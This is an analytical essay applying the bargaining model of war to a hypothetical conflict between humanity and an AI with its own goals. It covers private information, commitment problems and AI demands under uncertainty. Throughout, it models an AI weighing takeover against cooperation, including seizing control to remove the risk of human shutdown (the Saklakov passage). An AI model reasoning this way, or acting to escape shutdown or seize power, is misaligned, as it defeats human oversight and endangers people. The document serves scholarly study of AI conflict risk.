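# Whether information failures matter when AI holds an overwhelming capability advantage

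## The bargaining model of war and the meaning of an overwhelming advantage

In the bargaining model of war, which political scientists adapted from the economics of negotiation, two sides want the same thing and both lose something by fighting over it. Some division of the prize should therefore suit both better than a fight, so an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides failed to agree on one. One common explanation is private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own strength, its resolve or how much it would lose by fighting that the other does not. A side that misreads its opponent may demand too much or concede too little.

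Writers on AI safety have recently applied the model to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. There are two views on whether private information still causes fights when the AI is far stronger than humanity. One is that it does not, because such an AI would win any fight with almost no losses, so nothing it didn't know about humans could change its decision. On this view, private information would matter mainly when the two sides are roughly equal in strength. The other view is that it still can, because both sides must accept a settlement. However well the AI understood the situation, humans could misjudge the gap in strength, refuse the terms offered and resist with no hope of winning.

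### A fight as a costly lottery

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out the version of the model that writers on AI have since adopted. He wrote about two states, A and B. Here an AI takes A's place and humanity takes B's.

The stake is everything the AI and humans dispute, and its size is set at 1. A settlement gives the AI a share x and leaves humans 1 − x. The AI's current share, before any threats, is q. If the two sides fight, the AI wins the whole stake with probability p, and humans win it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting makes the AI lose c_A and humans lose c_H, each measured as a fraction of the stake. Fearon calls such a fight a costly lottery.

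Fighting is worth p − c_A to the AI on average, so it will accept any settlement in which x is at least p − c_A. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c_H to humans on average, and they keep 1 − x in a settlement, so they will accept any x up to p + c_H. These two limits are the sides' reservation values, the worst settlements they would accept rather than fight. The shares between the limits form the bargaining range.

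Suppose the sides are at parity, with p = 0.5, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting. A fight is worth 0.35 to each side, so both the AI and humans are better off with any x between 0.35 and 0.65 than with fighting. This range is 0.30 wide, which is the sum of the two losses. If neither side lost anything by fighting, the range would shrink to the single point x = p. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War* that when war brings losses, both sides do better if each gets a share equal to its chance of winning. The point x = p therefore always lies inside the range when fighting would hurt both sides.

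The present division, q, also matters. If q is 0.5, neither side gains by attacking. If q is 0.2, the AI would rather fight for an expected 0.35 than keep what it has, but humans can avoid war by conceding a larger share. How much they concede depends on who makes the offers. Fearon considers the case in which one side takes what it chooses and the other must accept this or fight. An AI in that position that knew p and c_H would raise x to 0.65, the most that humans would accept without fighting.

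Since the costs are fractions of the stake, they depend on what the fight is about as well as how destructive it is. Losing a hundred data centres is a large cost in a dispute over fifty of them, but a small one in a dispute over the world's industry. Fearon makes the same point about states with little to gain from beating each other, whose costs are large in the model even if neither expects much damage.

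Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There has to be some true probability p, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half. And the stake has to be divisible, at least through side payments or deals on other issues. Baliga and Sjöström add some simplifications common to this literature. The most questionable one here is that each side acts as a single agent, since it isn't obvious that either humanity or a population of AI systems does.

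### Why two sides that could settle might fight anyway

The model makes war a puzzle because, after any war, both sides can see that they would have done better to agree on the final division at the start and keep what they spent on fighting. Fearon criticized the usual explanations for overlooking this. For instance, showing that both sides expect to gain from a war is not enough. In the example at parity, each side expects 0.35 from fighting but would get 0.5 from an even split, so an explanation has to show what kept them from agreeing to the split.

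Fearon found two answers that he thought worked for rational leaders. (He allowed a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, but doubted that it explains much.)

One answer is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Ignorance alone is not enough, because the sides could share what they know. If humans knew that they would fight hard over some demand, they could announce it, and the AI could ask for less. But if the AI asked for less whenever humans made that announcement, humans who intended to give in would make it too. The AI would then learn nothing from it, and the risk of war would not change. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect in Berlin.

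Powell (2006) describes the tradeoff facing a state that does not know the other's reservation value. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the state with less for itself. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), such bargaining failures come from the bargainers' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve them by default.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. The main case is a shift in power. Suppose that a tenth of the stake's value lies in the present and nine tenths in the future, that p is 0.5 today and will soon be 0.95, and that fighting at either time would cost humans c_H = 0.15. Once the AI is stronger, p + c_H exceeds 1, so humans would give up everything rather than fight, and the AI can take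 the whole future. The most it can offer them now is therefore the present tenth, worth 0.1, while fighting today is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to them. If fighting would also cost the AI 0.15, both sides would prefer a permanent even split to war, but nothing would make the AI keep to that split once it was stronger.

A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.7 when it attacks first and 0.3 when humans do, and war costs each side 0.15, the AI will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.55, while humans will refrain only if the AI's share is at most 0.45.

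Nobody in these two examples is mistaken about anything, so neither example is an information failure, which is a fight that happens because the sides do not know, or do not agree on, the facts that would let them settle. Even if an overwhelming advantage eliminated information failures, the sides might still fight while one of them was gaining that advantage. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks while it still has a fair chance, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

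### Blainey's thesis

Fearon was partly correcting an older account by Blainey (1973), who argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and that they end when fighting has brought the two to agree. He called war "a dispute about the measurement of power". Before a war, each government has only an estimate of its bargaining power. If both estimates are high, each government demands more than the other will yield and expects to do well by fighting.

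To include this in the model, let p_H be the humans' estimate of p, the chance that the AI would win, and suppose the AI knows p itself. The AI still insists on at least p − c_A, but humans now concede at most p_H + c_H. The bargaining range disappears when p − p_H is greater than c_A + c_H. With the costs used above, that happens only if humans underestimate the AI's chance by more than 0.30. Beliefs are called mutually optimistic when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. Mutual optimism always narrows the range but does not always close it. Fearon gives an extreme case in which two parties dispute $100, a fight costs each of them $20, and each feels sure of winning. Both then value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives $80 to each.

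Blainey argued that unequal power keeps the peace, a conclusion that bears directly on AI. He based it on the European wars since 1700, and it contradicted the belief of many of his contemporaries that an even balance of power kept the peace. The eighteenth century had many indecisive wars followed by short periods of peace: the War of the Austrian Succession began within five years of the War of the Polish Succession, and the peace of 1748 lasted eight years. Long periods of peace followed decisive victories, such as those of 1815, 1871 and 1945, which left one side clearly stronger. The pattern is suggestive, but the cases are few and not all fit well. Blainey counts 1918 among the decisive endings, yet the peace after it lasted about twenty years, not much longer than the fifteen years after 1763 that he considers short.

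This history offers some support for both views about AI. A clear preponderance of power went with peace, as the first view predicts. But Blainey wrote of an *agreed* preponderance, and held that what matters is how leaders think power is distributed, whatever the actual distribution. The victors of 1815 and 1945 did not have to persuade anyone of their strength, because the losers had just learned it through years of war. An AI that had never fought humans would have no such record.

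Fearon disputed the thesis, arguing that agreement about strength does not guarantee peace. The sides may still be unsure of each other's costs, and a shift in power can cause a war even when both see it coming. He also asked how rational leaders could disagree about strength at all. Blainey attributed such disagreements largely to national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, reasoned that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from either private information or an error of judgement. Humans might underrate an AI for either reason, and the remedies would differ. Evidence can correct an estimate made without it, but may do little for someone who already has the evidence and misreads it.

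### Two parts of an overwhelming advantage

In the model, an AI has an overwhelming advantage when it is nearly certain to win (p is close to 1) and would lose almost nothing in winning (c_A is close to 0). Either condition can hold without the other, and how much humans can hope to keep depends on both.

| Situation | p | c_A | Least the AI would accept | Most humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
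| Parity | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Even odds, but a cheap fight for the AI | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Near-certain win at a high price | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Overwhelming advantage | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The second row describes an AI that fights an equally strong opponent with machines it can easily replace. People who discuss superiority tend to overlook the third row, where the AI is as sure of victory as in the fourth but would concede almost a third of the stake to avoid the fight. A range of settlements exists even in the fourth row, but it covers only the top fiftieth of the scale.

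Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI whose takeover always succeeds. The AI earns a steady reward each period and faces some chance of being shut down by humans. It can remove that danger permanently by seizing control, which requires a one-time sacrifice of reward. With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, and an AI that values each period's reward at 99% of the one before, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward and a takeover about 99, minus the sacrifice. So even though the AI is certain to win, it seizes control only if the sacrifice is less than about 49 periods' reward. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how large the sacrifice would be for a real system.

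Russia's leaders believed they were in a comparable position in 1904. According to Fearon, they thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Tsar and his advisers were still not eager for war, because they saw an Asian campaign as an expensive diversion from more important theatres. But they refused to make concessions because they assumed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it struck at once. Japan attacked and won. The case shows that a side can feel sure of winning and still be reluctant to fight because of the expense, and that a widely shared estimate of p can be badly wrong.

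Even an AI that could not lose may have a large c_A if humans have leverage over it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, names two sources of such leverage. The AI may depend on what humans supply, such as labour, chips and working institutions, and lose it when relations break down. Humans may also be able to do damage. If an AI could produce only 80% as much without human help, and humans could destroy a further 5% of its potential output, then it would lose a quarter of that output by breaking with them. In Fearon's terms, its c_A would be 0.25, even with p at 1.

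Mohseni's model keeps these quantities separate from capability, which is the AI's output per unit of resources. Raising capability does not by itself make an AI less dependent on humans, because it raises the AI's output with human help and its output alone in the same proportion. But if humans can destroy only a fixed amount, that amount becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the AI grows more productive. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to fade as AI improves, but assumes this rather than deriving it.

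Superior general capability also does not make victory in a particular conflict nearly certain. The probability p is the chance of winning one dispute, at a particular place and time, with the means then available. An AI could surpass every human scientist and still have poor odds in a dispute over its own off-switch if it ran on machines that its opponents owned and powered. Blainey understood national strength in a similar way. The Hoover Institution's review of his book lists seven components of it, including the ability to apply force in the chosen zone of war, the likely behaviour of outside nations, and unity at home. A country can lead the world in wealth and science and still be weak on several of these.

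Finally, in the model, any peaceful settlement counts as a success, even one that gives the AI 98% of everything in dispute. Mohseni stresses that such an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

### Goldstein's application to AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, published in *AI and Society*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI and humanity. Goldstein accepts that two sides with conflicting goals usually have reason to settle, because war destroys resources that both want. But the paper argues that information failures and commitment problems, which most often spoil settlements, are especially likely here because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in sudden jumps. Goldstein therefore considers war a serious risk and proposes to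 reduce it by measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more like humans and giving them a part in democratic institutions.

The paper's version of the model treats costs slightly differently. A fight destroys a fraction d of the stake, and the winner takes the rest. With even odds and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In Fearon's notation, this sets c_A equal to p × d and c_H equal to (1 − p) × d. The difference hardly matters near parity. But as p approaches 1, it implies that nearly all the cost falls on the AI and almost none on humans, because humans had so little chance of owning what the war destroyed. Deaths count as a cost only if they are part of the stake. Setting each side's cost separately makes more sense when the sides are very unequal.

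Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with human goals, the ability to reason strategically, and a roughly human level of power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. Goldstein excludes dramatically stronger ones because strategic models don't apply when one side is that much more powerful, as when humans step on ant-hills. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make a similar exception in their work on legal rights for AI. Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable systems because these may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

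The exclusion is based on what the AI would lose by fighting. It does not settle what humans would believe about their own chances, or whether they would accept the little that such an AI might offer. Goldstein describes human-level capabilities as a wide middle of the possible range. One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war?* rejected that description on LessWrong, the online forum where Goldstein posted the introduction. If the middle is narrow, AI systems could pass through it quickly, and the case that the paper leaves out would matter more.

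## Uncertainty about who would win, and why it peaks when the sides are even

The claim that information failures are mainly a problem when the sides are nearly even comes from an older argument by the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. In *World Politics* (1958), he argued that a much stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, while a much weaker side "would be plainly foolish to attempt battle". War should then be most common when the sides are closer in strength and the weaker one has some reason to fight.

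Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that this treats the stronger side's demand as fixed. A weaker opponent is more likely to accept any given demand, but the stronger side knows this and asks for more. Suppose that fighting would cost humans c_H = 0.05 and that everyone knows p. Humans will concede up to 0.55 at p = 0.5 and up to 0.95 at p = 0.9. An AI that makes the offers will demand exactly these amounts, so humans will be barely willing to accept in either case.

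Neither of these demands leads to war, because the AI asks for exactly what humans will concede. Powell notes that with full information, bargaining in his model never breaks down, whatever the distribution of power. So Organski's argument doesn't show which distributions of power lead to information failures, unless there is a further reason why evenly matched sides would know less about each other.

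### Reed's ultimatum game

*Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) supplied such a reason using an ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. The side making the offer does not know its chance of victory, but the side receiving it does. In this report's version, the AI makes the offer and humans know p, the AI's chance of victory, perhaps because they have defences that the AI has not discovered. The AI believes that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between a low value a and a high value b.

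The AI can safely demand a + c_H, which even the strongest humans it thinks possible will accept, or it can demand more and risk war if humans turn out to be strong. If it takes the risk, its best demand is b − c_A, and the chance of war is 1 − (c_A + c_H)/(b − a). Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, note that this game is peaceful only if the two costs together are at least as large as the width of the belief, b − a.

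Suppose war costs each side 0.15 and the AI believes its chance of winning, p, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Its safe demand is 0.40. If it demands 0.60, humans accept whenever p is above 0.45, which happens 60% of the time. The rest of the time the AI fights with an average 0.35 chance of winning, which is worth 0.20 after costs. Demanding 0.60 therefore brings the AI 0.44 on average, more than the safe 0.40, so it accepts a 40% risk of war. If the belief ran only from 0.40 to 0.60, the safe demand would be 0.55 and the AI would gain nothing by asking for more.

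According to *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015), Reed showed that war becomes less likely when a side's belief about p narrows but keeps the same average. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) finds a similar switch in a model of a government that must divide resources with an opposing group of unknown strength. When uncertainty is low, the government chooses divisions that ensure peace, and its share shrinks as uncertainty grows. When uncertainty is high, both its share and the probability of fighting grow with uncertainty.

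Reed then connected uncertainty to the balance of power, concluding from formal and statistical analyses that information asymmetries are greatest as states approach parity, and that this makes militarized conflict more likely there. The ultimatum game doesn't imply this connection by itself. Beliefs running from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.45 to 0.95 are centred on 0.50 and 0.70, but they are equally wide, and with the same costs they produce the same 40% risk of war. The parity claim therefore requires some reason why beliefs would be wider in the middle of the scale.

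### The variance of a win-or-lose outcome

If the AI wins with probability p, and a victory counts as 1 and a defeat as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). Variance is a standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. It peaks at 0.25 when each side is equally likely to win (p = 0.5) and falls to about 0.01 when p = 0.99.

This isn't enough by itself, because much of that variance is luck. Two sides that both know p is 0.5 face a coin toss, but they don't disagree and can split the stake evenly. An information failure requires doubt about p itself. Let m be a side's average estimate of p. From that side's point of view, the outcome has variance m(1 − m), which is the sum of the variance from luck that would remain if it learned p and the variance of its belief about p. The luck term can't be negative, so the variance of the belief can't exceed m(1 − m). A side whose average estimate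 is 0.5 might therefore have no idea what p is, while one whose average estimate is 0.99 cannot give much weight to values far below that.

| Chance that the AI wins | Variance of the outcome | Largest standard deviation of a belief with this average | Most that humans could underestimate the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
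| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) gives a fairer comparison because it is on the same scale as shares and losses from fighting. From the top row to the bottom, the variance falls by a factor of 25 but the standard deviation by only a factor of five. A belief that differs from its average by 0.10 can still matter when the AI would lose only 0.01 by fighting and humans not much more.

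The two middle columns show the danger peaking at parity, but this holds only if beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that when people put the AI's chance at 99%, it wins about 99 times in 100. Without that assumption, the largest possible underestimate grows with the AI's true chance of winning, as the last column shows. Humans can underestimate that chance by at most 0.50 at true parity, but by up to 0.99 when it is 0.99.

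Humans will refuse every deal the AI would accept if they underestimate its chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. At parity, with costs of 0.15 each, they would have to put the AI's chance below 0.20. Against an AI with p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01, and with c_H still at 0.15, they would only have to put it below 0.83. Humans who thought they had an 18% chance of winning, when they really had 1%, would therefore refuse every such deal.

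Good calibration would reduce this problem without removing it, because calibration describes a long run of estimates and any one of them can be far off. If people gave the AI a 60% chance in each of a hundred disputes, they could be perfectly calibrated even if the AI was almost certain to win some and an even match in the others. The limit m(1 − m) also depends on what people believe. An overwhelmingly strong AI that looked like an even match would leave humans as much room for doubt as a real even match, so the statistics support a claim only about apparent parity.

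There is also reason to doubt that leaders are well calibrated. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty about an opponent's military makes for peace when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their information is. Schub finds these errors most common when leaders have no combat experience, or when they leave the officials who manage diplomacy out of the estimate. Greater certainty can then make war more likely. Humans who felt 99% sure of defeating an AI would have very little uncertainty by the p(1 − p) measure, and they would be very hard to bargain with. (How badly people do misjudge AI is an empirical matter that no formula settles.)

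### Why doubts about strength are hard to bargain away

Uncertainty would matter less if the sides could overcome it with the right kind of negotiation. Whether they can depends on what they are uncertain about.

Suppose the two sides agree on p but do not know each other's costs. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Britain in the 1930s, when the Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. An arbitrator who knows p can propose x = p, which both sides prefer to war whatever their costs are. But a determined side then gets no more than a timid one. Fey and Ramsay prove that when costs might be as low as zero, this is true of every procedure that always keeps the peace, so a side can gain from its resolve only where there is some risk of war. If a procedure rewarded resolve without that risk, everyone would bluff, as in Fearon's account.

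Doubts about p are harder to deal with. According to Fey and Ramsay, there was little doubt before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well the Israeli army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. In such a case, one side's private information also affects what the other should expect from fighting, and there is no agreed p for an arbitrator to propose.

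Fey and Ramsay prove that some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the total costs of fighting are above a certain threshold, and that none can if they are below it. In Reed's game, when every value of p between a and b is equally likely, the threshold is half the distance from a to b. For the belief from 0.25 to 0.75, the threshold is 0.25 and the costs add up to 0.30, so peace can be guaranteed. For example, an arbitrator could propose x = 0.38. The AI would accept because it expects only 0.35 from a fight, and even the strongest possible humans would accept because they would keep 0.62 and expect 0.60 from a fight. The 40% risk of war in that example came from letting the AI make a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

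Suppose the belief now ranges from 0.10 to 0.90. The AI still expects 0.35 from fighting, but the strongest possible humans expect 0.75. These add up to 1.10, so no single division satisfies both. A division that gave strong humans more than weak ones would have to rely on humans' own reports of their strength, and weak humans would claim to be strong. An outside power could close the gap by adding 0.10 to the stake, a remedy that Fey and Ramsay discuss for wars between states, but in a conflict between AI and all of humanity it is hard to see who could add it.

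The proof covers every possible negotiation because it uses a theorem called the revelation principle. Any outcome of a negotiating procedure, however complicated the procedure, could also result from a scheme in which each side reports what it knows and has no reason to lie. So if no such scheme always keeps the peace, no procedure does. The only other requirement is that agreements be voluntary, so that either side can reject terms worse than what it expects from fighting.

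Alternatively, the AI may know its strength when humans do not. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a case like this, in which the informed side is either strong or weak. Suppose humans think there is a 20% chance that the AI is overwhelming, with p = 0.99, and an 80% chance that it is an even match. Let c_A be 0.01 and c_H be 0.15. An overwhelming AI will accept nothing below 0.98, which leaves humans 0.02. But the humans' average estimate of p is only about 0.60, so they value a fight at about 0.25 and would rather fight than accept 0.02. They could agree to give a larger share only to an overwhelming AI, but then an evenly matched AI would also claim to be overwhelming, unless the claim carried a risk of war.

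With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that an overwhelming AI fights at least 64% of the time under any procedure. Some procedure could guarantee peace only if humans thought the AI was at least about 67% likely to be overwhelming. Private information alone produces a war in this example, even though everyone is rational and the AI is nearly certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting. This is a direct counterexample to the view that information failures need real parity. It depends on Baliga and Sjöström's assumption that the informed side's private information cannot be verified, which here means that the AI cannot prove its strength.

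They also reject the claim that similar strength is most dangerous. In a version of their model where both sides have private information, the threshold for total costs depends on how widely p might vary rather than on its average. Two sides that agree they are nearly equal can settle close to an even split, but war may be unavoidable if they agree that one is stronger but not by how much.

This disagreement with Reed is narrower than it looks, because p cannot exceed 1 and its average therefore limits how widely it can vary. In Baliga and Sjöström's model the possible values lie symmetrically around the average. With an average of 0.75 they can cover a range of at most 0.50, and total costs of 0.25 are enough to make peace possible. With an average of 0.99 the range is at most 0.02, and costs of 0.01 are enough. The two sides therefore have very little to disagree about when both expect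 the AI to be almost certain to win, though they can still disagree a lot when they expect it to be merely the stronger side.

### When better information raises the risk of war

Fey shows that if ignorance about p causes wars, measuring p better prevents them in the long run but does not always do so before then.

In Fey's model, the side making the offer starts out treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then receives one noisy report, such as the result of a skirmish or a piece of intelligence. The report is good news with probability p and bad news otherwise. Either kind of news reduces the variance of the side's belief from 1/12 to 1/18. Yet if the total costs of fighting are below 0.25, bad news makes war more likely.

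With costs of 0.10 for each side, the side making the offer demands 0.90 when it has no report, and the risk of war is 80%. After bad news it lowers its demand to 0.70, but the risk rises to 84% because its opponent is now probably strong and the reduction is too small to make up for that. After good news it demands about 0.92, and the risk falls to 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so a report lowers the average risk from 80% to about 76%, even though it raises the risk half the time.

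Reed reached a more hopeful conclusion because he reduced the variance of the belief and kept its average fixed. Real evidence usually moves the average as well, and the demand moves with it. Additional reports remove the effect only slowly. With five reports and total costs below about 0.12, there is still at least a one-in-six chance of receiving news that makes war more likely than no news would. The risk of war goes to zero only as the number of reports grows very large. Fey also added a round of bargaining before the report arrives, but it made no difference because the opponent always refused the first offer.

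New information can increase uncertainty, as when a side that was sure of winning gets unexpected bad news. This could easily happen to humans facing a much stronger AI. If they began almost certain they would win and gradually learned the truth, their estimated chance of winning would have to pass through 50%, where uncertainty can be greatest. Fey finds that low total costs make these perverse effects more likely, and an AI with an overwhelming advantage has a cost c_A close to zero.

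### What the record of wars shows about parity

Reed's result falls on one side of a long dispute among statistical studies. Among those Powell lists, Siverson and Tennefoss found more stability when power was evenly distributed, while Kim and Moul found more when one side was clearly stronger. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even distribution was more stable in the nineteenth century but less stable in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman in their statistical work. Mansfield found a curved relation, with war least likely when power was even or when one side was much stronger.

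These studies may be measuring power badly. They usually use the capability ratio, which compares the material resources of two states. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) finds that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting who wins a militarized dispute. The paper applies machine learning to the same underlying data to build another measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicts outcomes about ten times as well. If the capability ratio predicts winners so poorly, two states with equal measured capabilities may not have had close to even chances of winning, and a correlation between equal capabilities and conflict is weak evidence about p. This objection applies as much to the studies that disagree with Reed as to Reed's own.

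This evidence isn't decisive, because states that can all see who would win tend to settle before a dispute starts. The disputes that occur may be the ones where the obvious indicators were misleading, in which case the ratio would look like a worse indicator in these data than it is in general.

Carroll and Kenkel also used their score to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and others, and got a different result. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits held most of the power. This is closer to Powell's view, that war comes from a mismatch between power and present shares, than to the parity claim. An AI with a small present share q and a p close to 1 would be an extreme case of this mismatch. But the finding does not show that information failures caused those conflicts, since a strong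 and dissatisfied state might fight for other reasons.

Bas and Schub (2016) question whether uncertainty leads to war at all. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, they argue that states are on average more prudent when outcomes are harder to predict, and that relative capabilities are a poor proxy for this kind of uncertainty. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarizes their finding as states opting out of wars whose outcomes are uncertain. This finding is compatible with Reed's argument. The role of luck may deter a risk-averse leader even when both sides agree on the odds, while private information about p still makes a settlement harder to find. Both effects could be strongest near parity, where the first would make war less likely and the second more likely.

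In *Inequality Amid Equality*, Crisher (2014) argues that uncertainty about the expected costs of fighting determines which evenly matched pairs are more likely to fight. This is a different kind of uncertainty from the one in Reed's game.

More direct tests of uncertainty have also had mixed results. Fey mentions a dataset by Kaplow and Gartzke that tries to measure military uncertainty and gives preliminary support to the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. He also cites Ramsay's study of battles, which found little support for the idea that wars end because fighting reveals information. Fey's model would suggest this result, since the same kind of news can make peace more likely in one case and less likely in another.

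When missing information causes a war, that information is, almost by definition, hard to observe beforehand. *War Is in the Error Term* therefore argues that if uncertainty causes wars, statistical models can explain only part of why they begin. Very unequal conflicts may also be missing from the data. Fey and Ramsay suggest that the German invasions of Denmark and Luxembourg in 1940 are better classed as capitulations than as wars, so counting only wars could make an overwhelming advantage look more peaceful than it was.

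## Uncertainty about the costs of fighting when one side is far stronger

As Fearon argued against Blainey, two sides can agree about who would win a war and still fight, because neither knows how much the other is prepared to lose. Humans will concede at most p + c_H, where p is the AI's probability of winning and c_H is the humans' cost of fighting, so an AI that knows p exactly but is unsure of c_H still doesn't know how much it can demand.

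The uncertainty can be about how much a side values the prize rather than about deaths and damage. Fey and Ramsay note that the mathematics is the same whichever of these the side hides. An AI might predict the course of a war in detail and still not know whether people would think the losses worth bearing.

Historians have attributed many wars to misjudgements of this kind. Fearon's examples include Japan's leaders, who in 1941 misjudged American willingness to fight a long war over the South Pacific, and the United States, which misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea. Baliga and Sjöström quote Blainey's account of Joseph of Austria, who sent troops into Bavaria in January 1778 because he wrongly expected that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight.

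Fearon also had some evidence that doubts about willingness to fight matter more in real crises than secrets about strength. If leaders often had secret information about strength, a tough stand by one side should make the other less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, but leaders very commonly revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. So even if an overwhelming advantage removed all doubt about p, doubt about willingness might remain as a common source of miscalculation.

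### When the AI makes the demand

Suppose the AI demands a share x, and humans either accept or fight. Both sides know p and c_A, but the AI does not know c_H and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture based on Fearon's model, works through this case.

Humans keep 1 − x if they accept and expect 1 − p − c_H if they fight, so they fight when c_H is less than x − p. This difference, m, is the AI's premium, the amount by which its demand exceeds its chance of winning. Since c_H is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the risk of war is m. The AI's average result is p + m(1 − c_A) − m², which is largest when m = (1 − c_A)/2. With c_A = 0.1, the best premium is 0.45. At p = 0.5, the AI therefore demands 0.95 and accepts a 45% risk of war.

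The formula for the best premium does not contain p. An AI that asks for slightly more gains the extra amount if humans accept, which happens with probability 1 − m. If the extra amount makes them fight, the AI loses the difference between its demand and the value of a war, which is x − (p − c_A), or m + c_A. Neither 1 − m nor m + c_A depends on p. An AI with p = 0.3 demands 0.75 and an AI with p = 0.4 demands 0.85, because humans will concede 0.10 more to the stronger AI. Both run the same 45% risk of war.

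Powell reports that Fearon found, in a 1992 paper, that the probability of war in his model is "completely insensitive" to the distribution of power. Political scientists call this result neutrality.

The 45% figure means little by itself, and how the risk changes with p is more informative. The calculation assumes an ultimatum and lets human costs range from zero to the whole stake. Lake and Wan (2025) also point out that war proved quite rare once analysts counted all the pairs of states that could have fought.

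| Chance that the AI wins | AI's demand | What humans keep if they accept | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 |

Neutrality ends at p = 0.55, where the AI's demand reaches the whole stake. A stronger AI would still prefer a premium of 0.45, but it can't demand more than the whole stake. Its demand stays at 1 as humans get weaker, so the premium shrinks to 1 − p, and the risk of war falls with it. In general, the risk is the smaller of (1 − c_A)/2 and 1 − p.

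Part of Organski's argument therefore holds despite Powell's objection. Once an AI demands everything, it can't ask for more, so additional strength does make war less likely. But humans avoid war in this case by giving up the entire stake.

The fall in risk near p = 1 does not depend on all costs being equally likely. Fearon's proof covers a broad class of beliefs about the weaker side's costs and includes the case in which the stronger side demands everything. Since x cannot exceed 1, humans can have reason to fight only if c_H is below 1 − p. At p = 0.99, war would have to cost them less than a hundredth of the stake.

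An overwhelming advantage gives the AI both a low cost of fighting (c_A), which makes it bolder, and a high probability of winning (p), which limits how much that boldness can matter. As c_A falls from 0.1 to 0, the best premium rises from 0.45 to 0.50, and Fearon proves that some risk of war always remains when the stronger side's costs are small enough. But at p = 0.99, the AI demands everything whether c_A is 0.1 or 0, and the risk of war is 1% in both cases.

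An important exception arises when the AI knows that human costs are small, say at most 0.02, because people care so much about the stake that the losses of war seem minor by comparison. If c_A is 0.001, the best premium is 0.0095, and about 47% of the possible values of c_H lie below it. At p = 0.99 the AI demands 0.9995 and runs a risk of war of about 47%, the same as it would run at parity with these costs. Baliga and Sjöström's version of the ultimatum game always meets this exception, because they assume that even the weaker side's highest possible cost is less than its chance of winning. Their condition for a risk of war therefore does not include p.

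So uncertainty about human costs becomes unimportant only when those costs are likely to be large compared with the humans' chance of winning. This seems a safe assumption for most wars against an AI with p = 0.99, since it is hard to imagine a serious war that costs its losers less than 1% of the value of what they are fighting over. It is less safe when people value what is at stake almost without limit.

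An AI could avoid the risk by demanding only p, which humans would accept whatever their costs. At p = 0.5 and c_A = 0.1, the AI would then get 0.50 instead of an average of about 0.70. At p = 0.99, it would get 0.990 instead of about 0.999. The gain from gambling is very small in the second case, but the AI in the model still has no reason to forgo it.

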